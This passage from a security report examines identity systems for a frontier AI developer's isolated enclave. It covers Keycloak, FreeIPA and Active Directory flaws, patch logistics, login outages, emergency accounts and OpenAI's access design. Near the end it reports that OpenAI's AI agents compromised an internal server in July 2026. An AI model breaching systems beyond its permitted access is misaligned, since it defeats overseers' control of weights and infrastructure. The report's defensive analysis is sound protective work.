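Smith, by contrast, told the Senate that "identity should be moved to the cloud", because every attack Microsoft had identified began on a victim's own premises. CISA also encouraged organisations to move their SAML logins to a cloud service. In its recovery guide, Microsoft told victims that the safest course after a signing key was stolen was to stop trusting AD FS and have the cloud authenticate users directly.

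Smith had good reasons besides Microsoft's interest in selling the service. A hosted provider can compare failed logins across millions of tenants and notice someone trying the same common password at many organisations, which no single customer could see. Its customers also have fewer servers to maintain. Smith said Microsoft had found that basic protections such as second factors and limited administrator rights were often missing in several federal agencies. But he added that moving to the cloud was "not a panacea".

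The advice depended on the hosted provider guarding its signing keys better than its customers had guarded theirs. That became harder to assume after Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key in 2023. The move did not end the forging of SAML tokens either. Semperis (2024) announced a variant called Silver SAML that attackers could use against applications that rely on Entra ID. Google Cloud's *Strategy Guide* (2026) still warned about the original technique and about the lack of a formal security boundary between an organisation's own network and its cloud services.

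Smith's advice is still sound for an organisation with a small security team and an AD FS server on its office network. But his comparison did not include an identity provider with its own directory and administrators, a signing key in a hardware security module and no route to the internet. A frontier AI developer could afford to build one, but it would have to monitor the server closely enough to detect an intruder itself, without relying on Microsoft to report one.

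## Keycloak, FreeIPA and Active Directory: flaws the operator must patch

A developer that builds its own provider would probably use Keycloak to issue tokens, with FreeIPA or Active Directory as the directory behind it. All three have had flaws that let an attacker without a login take over an administrator's account or gain equivalent rights. Without a hosted provider to fix such flaws, the developer has to learn of each one, test the update and install it. Most of these steps are slower in an enclave with few outside connections.

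### The software and its maintainers

Keycloak is a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project. According to its *Security Policy*, the project fixes serious flaws in the current version and may leave lesser ones for the next. It advises operators who cannot upgrade regularly to consider the Red Hat build, which offers long-term support for particular versions. In August 2026, for example, Red Hat fixed a critical flaw in two older versions, while users of the free edition had to upgrade to the newest one.

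FreeIPA is a directory for networks of Linux machines. It stores records of users, groups and machines, and it runs Kerberos, a login protocol in which a central server issues encrypted tickets that prove who someone is. Red Hat leads its development and sells support for it as part of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. FreeIPA suits an enclave whose servers run Linux, as most AI clusters do.

Active Directory does a similar job for Windows networks and also uses Kerberos. It is closed-source Microsoft software included with Windows Server. CISA (2024) called it the most widely used login and permissions system on corporate networks and said attackers routinely target it.

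A very small enclave might do without FreeIPA or Active Directory, because Keycloak can store users in its own database. That covers logins to web pages such as the job console, but the operator still needs a way to manage accounts on the Linux servers.

### Three flaws that needed no login

The most serious recent flaws in Keycloak and FreeIPA date from 2026. Zerologon, an Active Directory flaw, is older, but few since have been as damaging.

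| | Keycloak, CVE-2026-18963 | FreeIPA, CVE-2026-76578 | Active Directory, CVE-2020-1472 (Zerologon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fix | 18 August 2026 | By 7 September 2026 | 11 August 2020 |
| Access the attacker needed | A connection to the login pages | A connection to the directory server | A connection to a domain controller |
| Exploitation | On one list of exploited flaws after seven days | None known in September 2026 | Attacks within about six weeks |
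| Enclave without internet access | Exposed to machines that could reach the login pages, if "Forgot password" was on | Exposed to machines that could reach the directory | Exposed to machines that could reach a domain controller |

The Keycloak flaw was in the "Forgot password" page. Keycloak normally emails the user a link and lets them choose a new password only after they follow it. Red Hat's *Bug 2511595 (CVE-2026-18963)* (2026) explains that an attacker could use a crafted request to skip the email and set a new password. This worked for any account, including an administrator's. Red Hat logged the flaw on 5 August and announced it, with a fix, on 18 August. The fix for the free edition followed a day later.

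The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody had found evidence of attacks or a verified public exploit by 24 August, but the blog post *September Linux Patch Wednesday* (2026) dates the first public exploit code to 20 August. The post also says that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, added this one to its list on 25 August. Both accounts can be right if nobody had verified the early code and attackers began trying it a few days later, though attempts don't prove that anyone broke in. An operator should plan for the earlier date, which left two days from Red Hat's announcement to install the fix.

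An enclave could have avoided this flaw by turning off "Forgot password" in every realm, which was Red Hat's stopgap. The Hacker News noted that Univention's Nubus, which includes Keycloak, was unaffected because it leaves the feature off. An enclave whose researchers log in with hardware keys has little need for password resets by email. If the feature had been on, cutting off the internet would have kept out outside attackers but not someone who had hijacked a researcher's workstation, because researchers' browsers have to reach the login pages.

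A flaw announced in November 2026 affected how Keycloak checks the signed SAML messages it receives when users log in through another identity provider. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-117691* says that the code that checked the signature and the code that read the message interpreted some web requests differently. An attacker could therefore make Keycloak act on an unsigned message instead of the signed one, and log in as any user who normally came through the other provider. The error resembles CVE-2024-8698, an earlier flaw in Keycloak's SAML signature checking. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-117691* (2026) scores the new flaw 9.1 out of 10, and Red Hat listed no workaround. An attacker cannot use the flaw to impersonate users in an enclave that accepts no logins from other providers.

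### FreeIPA's administrator names

The FreeIPA flaw of September 2026 let an attacker with no account join the directory's administrator group. *September Linux Patch Wednesday* reported that ALT Linux, one distributor of FreeIPA, had a fix on 7 September and that exploit code was public two days later. Turning off an optional page would not help, because the enclave's machines need a connection to the directory to work. An attacker who compromised a single server could therefore gain control over who may use the weights.

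An earlier flaw, CVE-2025-4404, required more access but shows how hard it can be to repair a directory completely. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4404*, FreeIPA did not check that the administrator's Kerberos name was unique. An attacker who already had high privileges on one enrolled machine could create a service with the same name and receive a ticket identifying it as the administrator. Red Hat logged the flaw in May 2025 and scheduled disclosure for 17 June.

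The first fix protected the name "admin" but, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-7493*, not "root", which can also refer to the administrator. Red Hat had to issue more updates, and an operator that had promptly installed the first fix was still exposed to nearly the same attack. An enclave without internet access would have been exposed to both flaws, because the attack starts on a machine that already belongs to the directory.

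### Zerologon

Machines in an Active Directory network use a protocol called Netlogon to prove their identity to a domain controller. Microsoft had used encryption incorrectly in the protocol, so an attacker without a password could pass the check within seconds, after a few hundred attempts on average. The attacker could then change the domain controller's own password and take over the directory.

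Microsoft released the fix in August 2020 with few details. In September the Dutch security company Secura published a full explanation, and others soon released exploit code. Microsoft reported attacks before the end of the month. The US government gave its civilian agencies a weekend to install the update. Organisations that had installed it in August were safe from this attack, but many organisations had treated the update as routine because the first notice didn't indicate how easy the flaw was to exploit.

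### Getting a patch into the enclave

An operator of an isolated enclave has to complete five steps before a fix takes effect:

1. Staff read the notice and decide whether the flaw affects the enclave.
2. They install the update on a test copy and check that logins still work.
3. Someone with authority approves the change.
4. Staff download the update outside the enclave, check its signature and carry it in.
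5. They back up the live system, install the update and restart the service.

The first step can go wrong if staff watch only one source of news. Release notes from Keycloak (2026) named the password reset flaw on 19 August, but the project's security bulletin on it is dated 19 November. CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, relayed the bulletin a day later in *Vulnérabilité dans KeyCloak* (2026). Staff who relied on either notice would have learned of the flaw three months after the release notes named it.

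Operators sometimes learn of a flaw before they can install a fix. The security company Escape found that a restricted support account in Keycloak, which should have seen an empty user list, could get users' names and email addresses from another part of the software. Red Hat announced the flaw on 24 July 2026. Escape says the project corrected the code four days later, but Keycloak lists the fix in its release of 31 August, 38 days after the announcement. The flaw affected the kind of restricted support role a developer would need in order to match the limits of Okta's SuperUser.

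Testing an upgrade need not take long. The consultancy MLabs rehearses Keycloak upgrades on test data and publishes the results. Its *Keycloak CVE-2026-18963* (2026) reports that a system with 1,000 users was ready 24 seconds after an upgrade from version 26.7.1 to 26.7.3, with every account intact. A much larger upgrade, from version 21 with about 100,000 users, took 139 seconds in all. It also uncovered a missing database index that was not apparent from the software's own version record. Most of the hours or days in a real upgrade therefore go to staff preparing the test, examining the results and agreeing to proceed.

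Installing a patch without testing it would still be a mistake. Keycloak (2026) lists reports of sustained high processor load after an upgrade, slower administrative requests since version 26.7.1 and a fault introduced in 26.7.2. Those two versions had come out earlier the same month to fix security flaws. Two of the 20 security fixes in the August 31 release repaired incomplete earlier fixes. NCSC Ireland (2026), the country's cyber security agency, told operators to give the password reset fix the highest priority but to test it thoroughly before installing it.

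The isolated network adds most of its delay at the fourth step. Suppose an enclave receives updates once every 30 days and a flaw becomes public on a random day. The average wait is 15 days, before any time for testing. The next delivery would arrive within seven days only 23% of the time. In the other cases, a flaw like the one in Keycloak would be on a list of exploited flaws before the fix arrived. An enclave therefore needs an emergency route for updates, with people on call to approve and carry them.

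Government deadlines suggest how fast that route should be. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reported that CISA gave US civilian agencies three days in August 2026 to fix an Oracle server flaw under active attack. Oracle had released the patch in January and exploit attempts had begun soon afterwards, so agencies that waited for the order had been exposed for seven months.

Fast patching leaves little time to inspect a release for malicious code, but a short delay would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. A known flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in is a more immediate danger than a malicious release, at least in an enclave whose servers cannot connect out to an attacker. The developer could install fixes for such flaws within a day or two and collect the rest into a monthly update. If two days is too long, the developer can close the enclave to users until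 the fix is installed.

### More flaws, found faster

Operators of Keycloak had far more to patch in 2026 than in earlier years. The tracking site stack.watch counted 38 published flaws in Red Hat's build in 2024, 27 in 2025 and 266 in 2026 by late November. Their average severity rose slightly over the last year, from 5.6 to 6.2 out of 10, so the increase isn't only trivial reports. Keycloak's release notes list security fixes in at least 11 versions between 10 February and 31 August, about one every three weeks.

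August was the busiest part of that period. Expert Insights' *Keycloak Fixed 20 CVEs in Two Weeks, Four Allowing Account Takeover* (2026) covers the releases of 5 and 19 August, which together fixed 20 flaws. The release of 31 August fixed another 20, for a total of 40 in 26 days. Red Hat offered no stopgap for three of the four takeover flaws, so operators could only install the update or turn off the affected feature themselves.

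AI-assisted searches probably explain part of the rise. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits began a project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in the first week. The company's later post, *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), reported that one AI run found two potentially serious flaws in Keycloak's SAML code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-16442* credits a Trail of Bits researcher with finding a SAML login flaw, fixed on 5 August, that may well be one of the two.

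Keycloak's maintainers have had to adapt to the volume of reports. Their policy is to welcome AI-assisted reports but reject any report without a working demonstration, and the project pays no rewards for finding flaws. Trail of Bits said maintainers were already stretched before the new reports arrived. If they fall behind, operators wait longer for fixes to flaws that others may find with the same models.

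The evidence that AI has shortened the time from notice to attack is weaker. Attacks using Zerologon were reported about six weeks after its fix in 2020, and the Keycloak flaw took one week to reach a list of exploited flaws in 2026, but these are only two cases, and the notices differed. Microsoft disclosed little about the flaw in its notice, while Red Hat's description showed attackers which page to examine. A skilled person could have compared the old and new Keycloak code and written an exploit in two days without AI. However, AI has clearly helped to uncover old flaws. The same blog's April review describes one in Apache ActiveMQ, a messaging program, that someone found with AI after it had gone unnoticed for 13 years. CISA had added it to its list of exploited flaws by mid-April.

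An enclave can ignore some of these fixes. Of the 20 in the 31 August release, two concern managing separate organisations and two concern exchanging tokens from Microsoft or Google, and an enclave is likely to need neither feature. Another five concern fine-grained administrator permissions, which are harder to give up because they let support staff work without full control. The developer also has to track flaws in the outside libraries Keycloak uses, which accounted for three of the eight fixes on 19 August.

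### Active Directory's weak settings

A fully patched directory can still have settings that let an ordinary user become an administrator. In September 2024 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries published a guide to 17 common ways of attacking Active Directory. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* attributes Active Directory's vulnerability partly to permissive default settings and complex relationships and permissions. An attacker can often start with any employee's account and use its default read access to much of the directory to find weak points.

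The main weaknesses in Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) look quite different in a new directory that serves only an enclave:

| Weakness | What an attacker gains | In a small, new directory |
|---|---|---|
| Service accounts with weak passwords | Encrypted data that any user can request and use to guess the password offline | Few such accounts, each with a long random password |
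| Ordinary users can add machines, up to ten each by default | A machine account under the attacker's control | Administrators set the limit to zero |
| Servers trusted to act as any user who connects | An administrator's credentials, if one connects to a compromised server | Probably no need for such servers |
| Passwords left in old policy files | Passwords that any user can read | No old files |
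| Certificate rules that let users request a certificate in someone else's name | A login as an administrator | Possible if the enclave issues its own certificates |
| Links to other directories and to Entra ID | A route in from a less secure system | None if the directory stands alone |

A large company usually has these weaknesses because its directory is old and serves many purposes. For example, it may have a service account created 12 years ago for a program that still runs, or a link to the directory of a company it bought. Administrators leave these in place because removing them might break something. An enclave's directory would be new and have only a few hundred users, so the developer could begin with strict settings and question every exception. Using FreeIPA would also avoid the weaknesses specific to Windows, such as the old policy files.

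But a small directory gives little protection once an attacker has an administrator's account. Several of the guide's 17 techniques begin with that access, including copying the directory's password database, forging Kerberos tickets and stealing the key that signs SAML tokens, as the SVR did from AD FS servers.

The guide recommends dividing administration into tiers. This keeps the most powerful accounts away from less secure systems, where an attacker could steal their credentials (Apostol, 2024, *Five Eyes Alliance Agencies Provide Guidance on Protecting Active Directory from Intrusions*). An enclave can enforce this more easily than a large company because it has fewer machines and can give its directory administrators separate workstations. But it may also have so few administrators that the same two or three people manage the directory, the identity provider and the servers. An attacker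 who hijacks one administrator's access would then control all three systems.

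## Outages and lost directories: Maersk, Google and Microsoft

An intruder who takes over a directory can also destroy it. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped out the self-operated Active Directory of the Danish shipping company Maersk, and staff rebuilt it from one surviving copy. Hosted providers also have outages, which usually last hours and result from the providers' own mistakes. Automated systems made harmful changes that locked out Google users in December 2020 and Microsoft users in March 2021. An enclave needs a plan for restoring its directory and a rule for who gets access while normal logins are down.

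### Maersk loses its domain controllers

NotPetya reached Maersk through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program that the company used in Odessa. Hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence had tampered with the update, much as the SVR later did with Orion. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had designed it to destroy data.

NotPetya spread by exploiting a Windows flaw and stealing login credentials from the machines it infected. Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that Maersk had patched the flaw. However, a domain administrator had logged in to the M.E.Doc server the day before, and the malware used that person's credential to reach the rest of the network. Banks said it infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

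Maersk's losses included about 150 domain controllers. Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), in *NotPetya*, found that the company had backups for most of its individual servers but none for the domain controllers. Without the directory those controllers held, the restored servers could not have checked who was allowed to use them.

One domain controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the attack. Many accounts place it in Ghana. Steinberg and colleagues write that one employee carried the drive from Ghana to Nigeria and another flew it to Britain. Banks said the controller was in Lagos, Nigeria, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), and Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief after the attack, said the same in SE Radio's *Andy Powell on Lessons Learned from a Major Cyber Attack*. Lagos is probably right, because Banks directed the recovery.

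Powell gave two different recovery times for the directory. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, he said it took nine days, and that companies should aim for 24 hours because they can't repair anything else until the directory is back. He later told SE Radio that the directory was running again in two to three days and the core network in nine days to two weeks. The shorter figure may refer to the first working controllers. Banks thought the Lagos copy had saved as much as four weeks.

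### Why 150 copies were not a backup

Domain controllers replicate the directory by sending each other their changes. If one fails, users can log in through another, and staff can rebuild the failed one from the others. Maersk relied on this and had not planned for losing every controller at once. But they all ran Windows on a connected network and had the same administrators, so a single cause could destroy every one.

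Replication also doesn't protect against quieter attacks. If an intruder deletes a group or adds an account, the controllers copy that change to one another like any other. A backup has to preserve an earlier state where nobody on the network can alter it, as the power cut in Lagos did by accident.

Maersk's online backups failed for the same reason as its controllers. Powell said that NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy such backups, and Banks concluded that a company must assume attackers will hit any backup attached to its network. Even the backups that survived were hard to use because their index was on an infected server.

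An enclave can avoid most of this cheaply. Its directory has a few hundred users, so a full copy fits on a small drive that staff can disconnect and lock away. They should keep paper copies of the restoration instructions and the list of backups with the drive. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reported that Powell also wanted a routine for checking that offline backups work. An enclave could do this by restoring the copy onto spare machines and logging in.

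With weekly backups, a restored directory can be up to seven days out of date and may restore access for someone the developer has since dismissed. Staff therefore have to use a separate record to reapply every removal before they reopen the enclave. If the intruder added an account before the backup, the restored directory will contain it, so the developer also needs several older copies. The backup drives hold password data that a thief could attack without time pressure, so they need to be encrypted and kept in a guarded safe.

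If every copy of the directory were lost, a small enclave could still start again. Checking 300 people in person and registering their new hardware keys, at ten minutes each, would take 50 hours of work, or one long day for five staff. Maersk could not have done this because it had tens of thousands of users.

A hosted directory would probably have survived NotPetya, because the malware spread through Maersk's own network and the vendor's servers would have been outside it. Hosting does not protect against an intruder who logs in to the tenant as an administrator and deletes its users, so a customer still needs its own record of accounts and groups.

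### Google, December 2020

Google's User ID Service holds an identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. In October 2020 Google registered it with a new system for allocating resources such as storage. Google's explanation, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, gives this sequence:

1. Staff leave parts of the old quota system in place, and these wrongly report that the User ID Service is using nothing.
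2. A grace period delays any enforcement, so the error has no effect for weeks.
3. The grace period ends, and the automated system cuts the service's quota to match its apparent use.
4. The service runs out of storage quota, and its account data becomes outdated.
5. The service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so logins fail worldwide.

Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover the case of a single service reporting zero use. The grace period gave staff weeks to notice the false reading, but nobody did. Its drawback was that it delayed the failure until long after the change that caused it.

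The outage lasted 47 minutes, from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time on 14 December. It affected people who had already logged in as well as those trying to log in. Google could not verify users' requests and returned errors on "virtually all authenticated traffic", according to the statement in The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020).

### Microsoft, March 2021: a key removed too early

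A provider rotates its signing keys so that a stolen or forgotten one does not work forever. Relying parties need the matching public keys, so the provider has to change keys in a particular order:

1. Create a new key pair and publish the new public key beside the old one.
2. Wait until every relying party has fetched the new public key.
3. Start signing with the new private key.
4. Wait until every token signed with the old key has expired.
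5. Remove the old public key from the published list.

If relying parties fetch the list every 24 hours and tokens last ten minutes, the first wait is at least 24 hours and the second at least ten minutes. Skipping either wait makes relying parties reject genuine tokens.

At 19:00 UTC on 15 March 2021, Microsoft's automation removed a key from the published list of signing keys for Azure AD (now Entra ID), although the key was still being used to sign tokens. According to the company's preliminary findings, relayed by Turscak (2021) in *Notification*, staff had marked the key "retain" for a complicated migration between clouds, but a bug made the automation ignore the mark. As applications fetched the new list, they stopped accepting tokens signed with that key, and their users could no longer get in.

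Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, but applications that had stored the faulty version kept rejecting tokens until they fetched the restored one. The last affected services recovered at 09:25 the next day, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

Two of Microsoft's safeguards were incomplete. Its system for making changes in stages covered adding a signing key, but coverage for removing one was not due until the middle of the year. Microsoft was also introducing a backup login service, but it could only issue tokens, and applications still needed the faulty list to check them.

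Microsoft made the opposite mistake that same month, when it postponed retiring the 2016 consumer key that Storm-0558 later used. A developer that runs both the provider and the job console can use its own records to tell when a key is safe to remove. It stops signing with the old key, waits, and checks that the console has accepted no recent tokens signed with it. It should keep a copy of the old public key so that it can restore the key if it removed it too early, unless it is removing the key because someone stole it.

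An enclave that carried in Microsoft's public keys by hand might have escaped the outage, since its console would have kept using the earlier list. The same delay in updating the list would be dangerous if Microsoft had removed the key because it had been stolen.

### Microsoft, February 2026: programs that could not get tokens

Programs on Microsoft's Azure cloud can log in with managed identities, which are service accounts that get tokens without a stored password. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that this system failed in two US regions for almost six hours on 3 February 2026.

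The evening before, an automated security policy had blocked access to files that Azure needs to set up virtual machines. When Microsoft reversed the change, a large backlog of work restarted at once and overloaded the managed identity service in the East US region. Programs automatically retried their failed requests, which added to the load. Azure then redirected many of the retries to West US, which overloaded that region as well.

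Engineers added capacity twice without success because the retries grew faster than the service could recover. They then removed all traffic, repaired the machines and let requests back in gradually. Microsoft said customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact.

A self-operated identity provider could also be overloaded when it restarts after a fault, because thousands of the enclave's servers may request tokens in the same second. The developer can program the servers to wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts, and can rehearse a restart under full load.

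| Outage | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | Malware destroyed the directory | Two to nine days for the directory |
| Google, December 2020 | Automated quota cut | 47 minutes |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | Automation removed a key in use | 2 hours 5 minutes to the repair; over 14 hours to full recovery |
| Google, September 2025 | Login system ran out of capacity | 1 hour 13 minutes |
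| Microsoft, February 2026 | Overload after a misapplied policy | 5 hours 57 minutes, for software in two regions |
| Google, April 2026 | Suspected faulty software change | 12 hours 42 minutes, for hardware keys |

Google (2025) ended the September 2025 outage by adding 50% more copies of the overloaded component. Few developers could find the fault and add the machines in little more than an hour. But a small identity provider with a fixed set of users avoids some causes of failure. For example, outsiders cannot flood its login page with traffic if the page is unreachable from the internet. Such floods disrupted service for Okta customers with their own web addresses in December 2025, first for 42 minutes and then for 136, according to Okta's explanation in Pingoru's *Issues with Custom Domain in Cell OK7* (2025).

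### What continues to run in the enclave

A training job that has already started can continue computing without the identity provider. It needs a new token only if the old one has expired when it has to do something that requires one, such as reading more data from storage.

Suppose each job has an eight-hour storage token and renews it halfway through. When an outage begins, each token has between four and eight hours left. An outage as long as Microsoft's in February 2026 would stop about 49% of the jobs. If the jobs renewed only at the last moment, the same outage would stop about 74%. With 24-hour tokens renewed halfway through, every token would have at least 12 hours left and no jobs would stop, but a thief could use a stolen token for up to a day. A job that crashes during the outage may also be unable to restart, so jobs should save their progress often.

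Researchers with open sessions may be able to keep working during an outage, depending on whether the relying party checks with the provider again after login. During a Google login fault in December 2022, a US college reported that existing connections worked while new logins failed (CIT Geneseo, *Google Authentication Outage*, 2022). A console that checks each request against the provider's records can shut out a dismissed employee at once and detect some forged tokens, but it stops working whenever the provider is down.

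Security staff also lose some control in an outage. Part of Okta's European service was in read-only mode for 42 minutes on 13 October 2026, according to Okta's *System Status* (2026). An administrator who discovers a hijacked account while the service is read-only probably cannot disable it at the provider. The enclave therefore needs its own way to end sessions, stop jobs and cut network connections.

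### Refusing entry

The job console should refuse anyone whose identity it cannot check. If it admitted people during an outage, an attacker could get in by causing one, and flooding or crashing a login server is much easier than stealing its signing key. Google's User ID Service also refuses requests when its data is outdated, because that data might still list a closed account as active.

Under the rule, an outage can close the enclave, which costs money. Admitting people unchecked is cheaper on average only if the added chance of theft that day is below the cost of closing for a day divided by the cost of losing the weights. If closure costs $5 million and theft $5 billion, that threshold is one in 1,000. A developer that expects attacks from intelligence services could hardly be confident that the added risk is so low, particularly when the attacker may have caused the outage.

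A comparison in dollars also understates the difference, because a developer can restart a training job delayed by a closure but cannot recall a stolen copy of its weights. Even Maersk, whose disaster was far worse than a day without logins, rebuilt its systems and recovered. Estimates of the disaster's cost run from $250 million to the $700 million that Banks gave in 2025.

A long closure creates a security risk because people look for ways around it. Maersk's staff took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts. Researchers under pressure might move code or results to less secure systems, so the developer should tell them beforehand what work they can do elsewhere.

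### Emergency accounts

When the identity provider cannot log anyone in, someone still has to get into the enclave to repair the provider. The developer therefore needs an emergency account that the servers check locally, without consulting the provider or the main directory. A developer that rents a hosted provider also has to run this small login system itself, because an emergency account inside the vendor's tenant would fail along with the tenant.

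The emergency account is an attractive target because it bypasses the normal checks and works when monitoring may also be down. One powerful credential can do a lot of damage, as it did at Maersk. Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines there if administrators had received their rights on request and for limited periods. The emergency account has to exist permanently, so the developer needs to limit it in other ways.

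The account could allow logins only from a terminal inside the enclave, and only with two hardware keys that different people keep in separate safes. It should be able to repair the identity provider and restore the directory, but not to read the weights. This limit is imperfect, since someone who can repair the directory can usually add a user to it. Each login should therefore set off an alarm outside the enclave, and a second team should compare the directory before and after the repair. Staff should replace the credentials after every use and practise the procedure, including when a keyholder is away.

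Ordinary users need a fallback too, and it can weaken the login it replaces. In April 2026, people could not use hardware keys to sign in to Google Workspace for nearly 13 hours. Google (2026) advised administrators to revoke a user's key, issue a backup code and have the user register the key again after signing in. An impostor who phoned for a code that day would have been hard to distinguish from a user who was really locked out. An enclave can avoid remote resets by requiring researchers to collect any replacement credential in person, though they may lose a day's work.

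## OpenAI's research environment and the SL5 draft standard

In June 2024 OpenAI described how its researchers logged in to the supercomputers that trained its models. It used an identity provider hosted by Microsoft but built its own service to decide who could reach the model weights. Its description is the most detailed public account of such a system from a frontier AI developer. The SL5 draft standard, from March 2026, calls for a much stricter environment with no connection to the internet, but does not specify who should run the identity provider.

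### The design of June 2024

OpenAI rented its research computers from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran them with Kubernetes, which distributes jobs across many machines. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) names Entra ID as the foundation for logins. Entra ID could assess the risk of a new session and flag unusual logins, which supplemented OpenAI's own detection tools.

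Entra ID established who a researcher was. OpenAI's in-house service, AccessManager, controlled what that person could use. In outline, a researcher got access to weights like this:

1. The researcher searches AccessManager for the storage they need.
2. A language model, GPT-4, suggests a role that includes access to that storage.
3. AccessManager sends the request to the approvers that its policy names for that role.
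4. Because the storage holds weights, more than one person has to approve.
5. The researcher gets access for a fixed period and loses it at the end unless someone renews the grant.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to steer people away from broad roles that would have given them more access than they needed. If it suggested the wrong role, the researcher or the approvers could reject the suggestion.

OpenAI also protected the weights with private network links, which reduced the storage's exposure to the internet, and let the research environment send data only to approved outside addresses. Several people had to approve any change to the infrastructure code. OpenAI did not publish the number of approvers or how long access grants lasted, and it deliberately withheld its detection methods. It also wrote that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, and that other controls compensated for them.

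### What AccessManager could contain

AccessManager gave good protection against the theft of one ordinary account. In 2023 the Okta intruders used stolen session tokens to act as customers' administrators. A thief who took over an OpenAI engineer's session in the same way would have had only that engineer's current access. To reach the weights, the thief would have needed a new grant, and at least two people would have seen the unexpected request. The same check applied to a dishonest employee acting alone.

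An attacker who could forge Entra ID tokens would have been much harder to stop, because they could have posed as someone who already had access. Expiring grants are a weak defence against forgery because the attacker can choose among all the users. Suppose 50 people qualify for access to the weights and each independently holds a live grant 10% of the time. A thief with one of those accounts has a 10% chance of finding a live grant at any given moment, while a forger who can pose as any of the 50 has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

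The forger could also have requested a new grant under one name and approved it under two others. This assumes that approvers logged in to AccessManager through Entra ID, which OpenAI did not state but which seems likely. Adding approvers would not have helped. If an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking any particular account, and the hijackings are independent, the chance of hijacking one requester and two particular approvers is one in a million. If the same attacker has a 0.1% chance of being able to forge tokens, that chance stays at one in 1,000 whether the policy asks for two approvers or ten. In general, with *k* approvers, the risk is roughly

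*q* + *p*^(*k*+1)

where *p* is the chance of hijacking one account and *q* the chance of forging tokens. Once *k* reaches two or three, almost all the remaining risk is *q*, which depends on Microsoft. To reduce it, the approvers would have to prove their identity in some way that did not rely on Entra ID.

A third route might have bypassed AccessManager. The weight storage checked users through Azure, so an approval in AccessManager presumably took effect only once it became a permission in Azure. Someone who took over OpenAI's directory, as Mollema's flaw would have allowed in 2025, could probably have added that permission directly. OpenAI's automated systems enforced the expected configuration of its infrastructure, usually several times a day. They might have removed the extra permission, but perhaps hours after the attacker had used it.

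The network rules would still have slowed all three attacks, because an attacker with a forged login also needed access to OpenAI's network and a way to get the weights out. Researchers connected to the research environment through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic. If the VPN also relied on Entra ID, the forged login would have let the attacker into the network, leaving only the limits on outgoing traffic to slow the attack.

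### Why a rented cloud is also an identity supplier

If OpenAI had replaced Entra ID with Keycloak on its own servers but kept its computers and storage on Azure, the job console would have relied on Keycloak for logins, and nobody at Microsoft could have forged one. But anyone with valid Azure credentials could still have opened the storage, because Azure controls access to the storage it rents out. An attacker who compromised Azure's identity service could therefore have reached the storage without logging in to the console.

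The same service controls the machines. A cloud administrator can usually copy a disk, start a new machine beside the existing ones or change the network rules through the cloud's own management pages. None of these actions involves the customer's login server.

A developer could set Azure to accept logins from Keycloak. This is convenient, but an attacker could still get in by compromising Microsoft's service, and could now also get in with Keycloak's signing key, as the SVR did with keys from AD FS servers. A self-operated provider in front of a rented cloud therefore protects the applications that trust only that provider, such as the console, but not the storage and machines underneath.

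Other clouds have the same layer. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, part of the chip company's requirements for AI clouds, expects the platform itself to do the following:

- check the signature, issuer, audience and expiry of users' login tokens
- give machines and programs short-lived credentials
- limit each role to particular actions on the cloud's services
- use a directory to decide who may read stored files.

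A customer may be able to supply the tokens from its own identity provider, but the cloud's software still checks them. Microsoft's 2023 and 2025 failures were both faults in such checks. NVIDIA only requires clouds to keep audit logs for 30 days, which is less time than Storm-0558 spent in some mailboxes, so a developer should keep its own copies for longer.

Encryption can reduce this dependence. If the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key outside the cloud, someone who copies the storage gets only unreadable data. Keeping the key in the cloud's own key service gives much less protection, because the same identity service usually decides who may use the key. The weights must also be readable while a model runs, so the chips need a way to decrypt them without exposing them to the cloud's staff or software. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists trusted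 computing for AI chips and guaranteed isolation between tenants among six measures for future infrastructure.

A developer can completely remove the cloud company from its login system only by running the machines itself. It can still rent the building and the power supply, as long as the landlord has no administrative access to the computers. Running the machines is a far larger project than installing Keycloak, but installing Keycloak alone does not provide the same benefits.

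### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents compromised a self-hosted software server on its internal network in July 2026. A developer that runs its own identity provider therefore has to protect it from the AI systems the developer is testing as well as from outsiders.

OpenAI tightened its research environments over the following weeks. On 7 August, it announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of its more capable models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work with its then-unreleased model Astra wherever that work did not meet the new rules.

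A second announcement on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reported two changes directly relevant to identity systems. OpenAI had removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, the access rights that a person or program holds all the time. It had also designed new network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service would not be enough for an attacker to reach the internet or another internal network. The work was expensive and delayed research, and many Astra jobs were still on hold.

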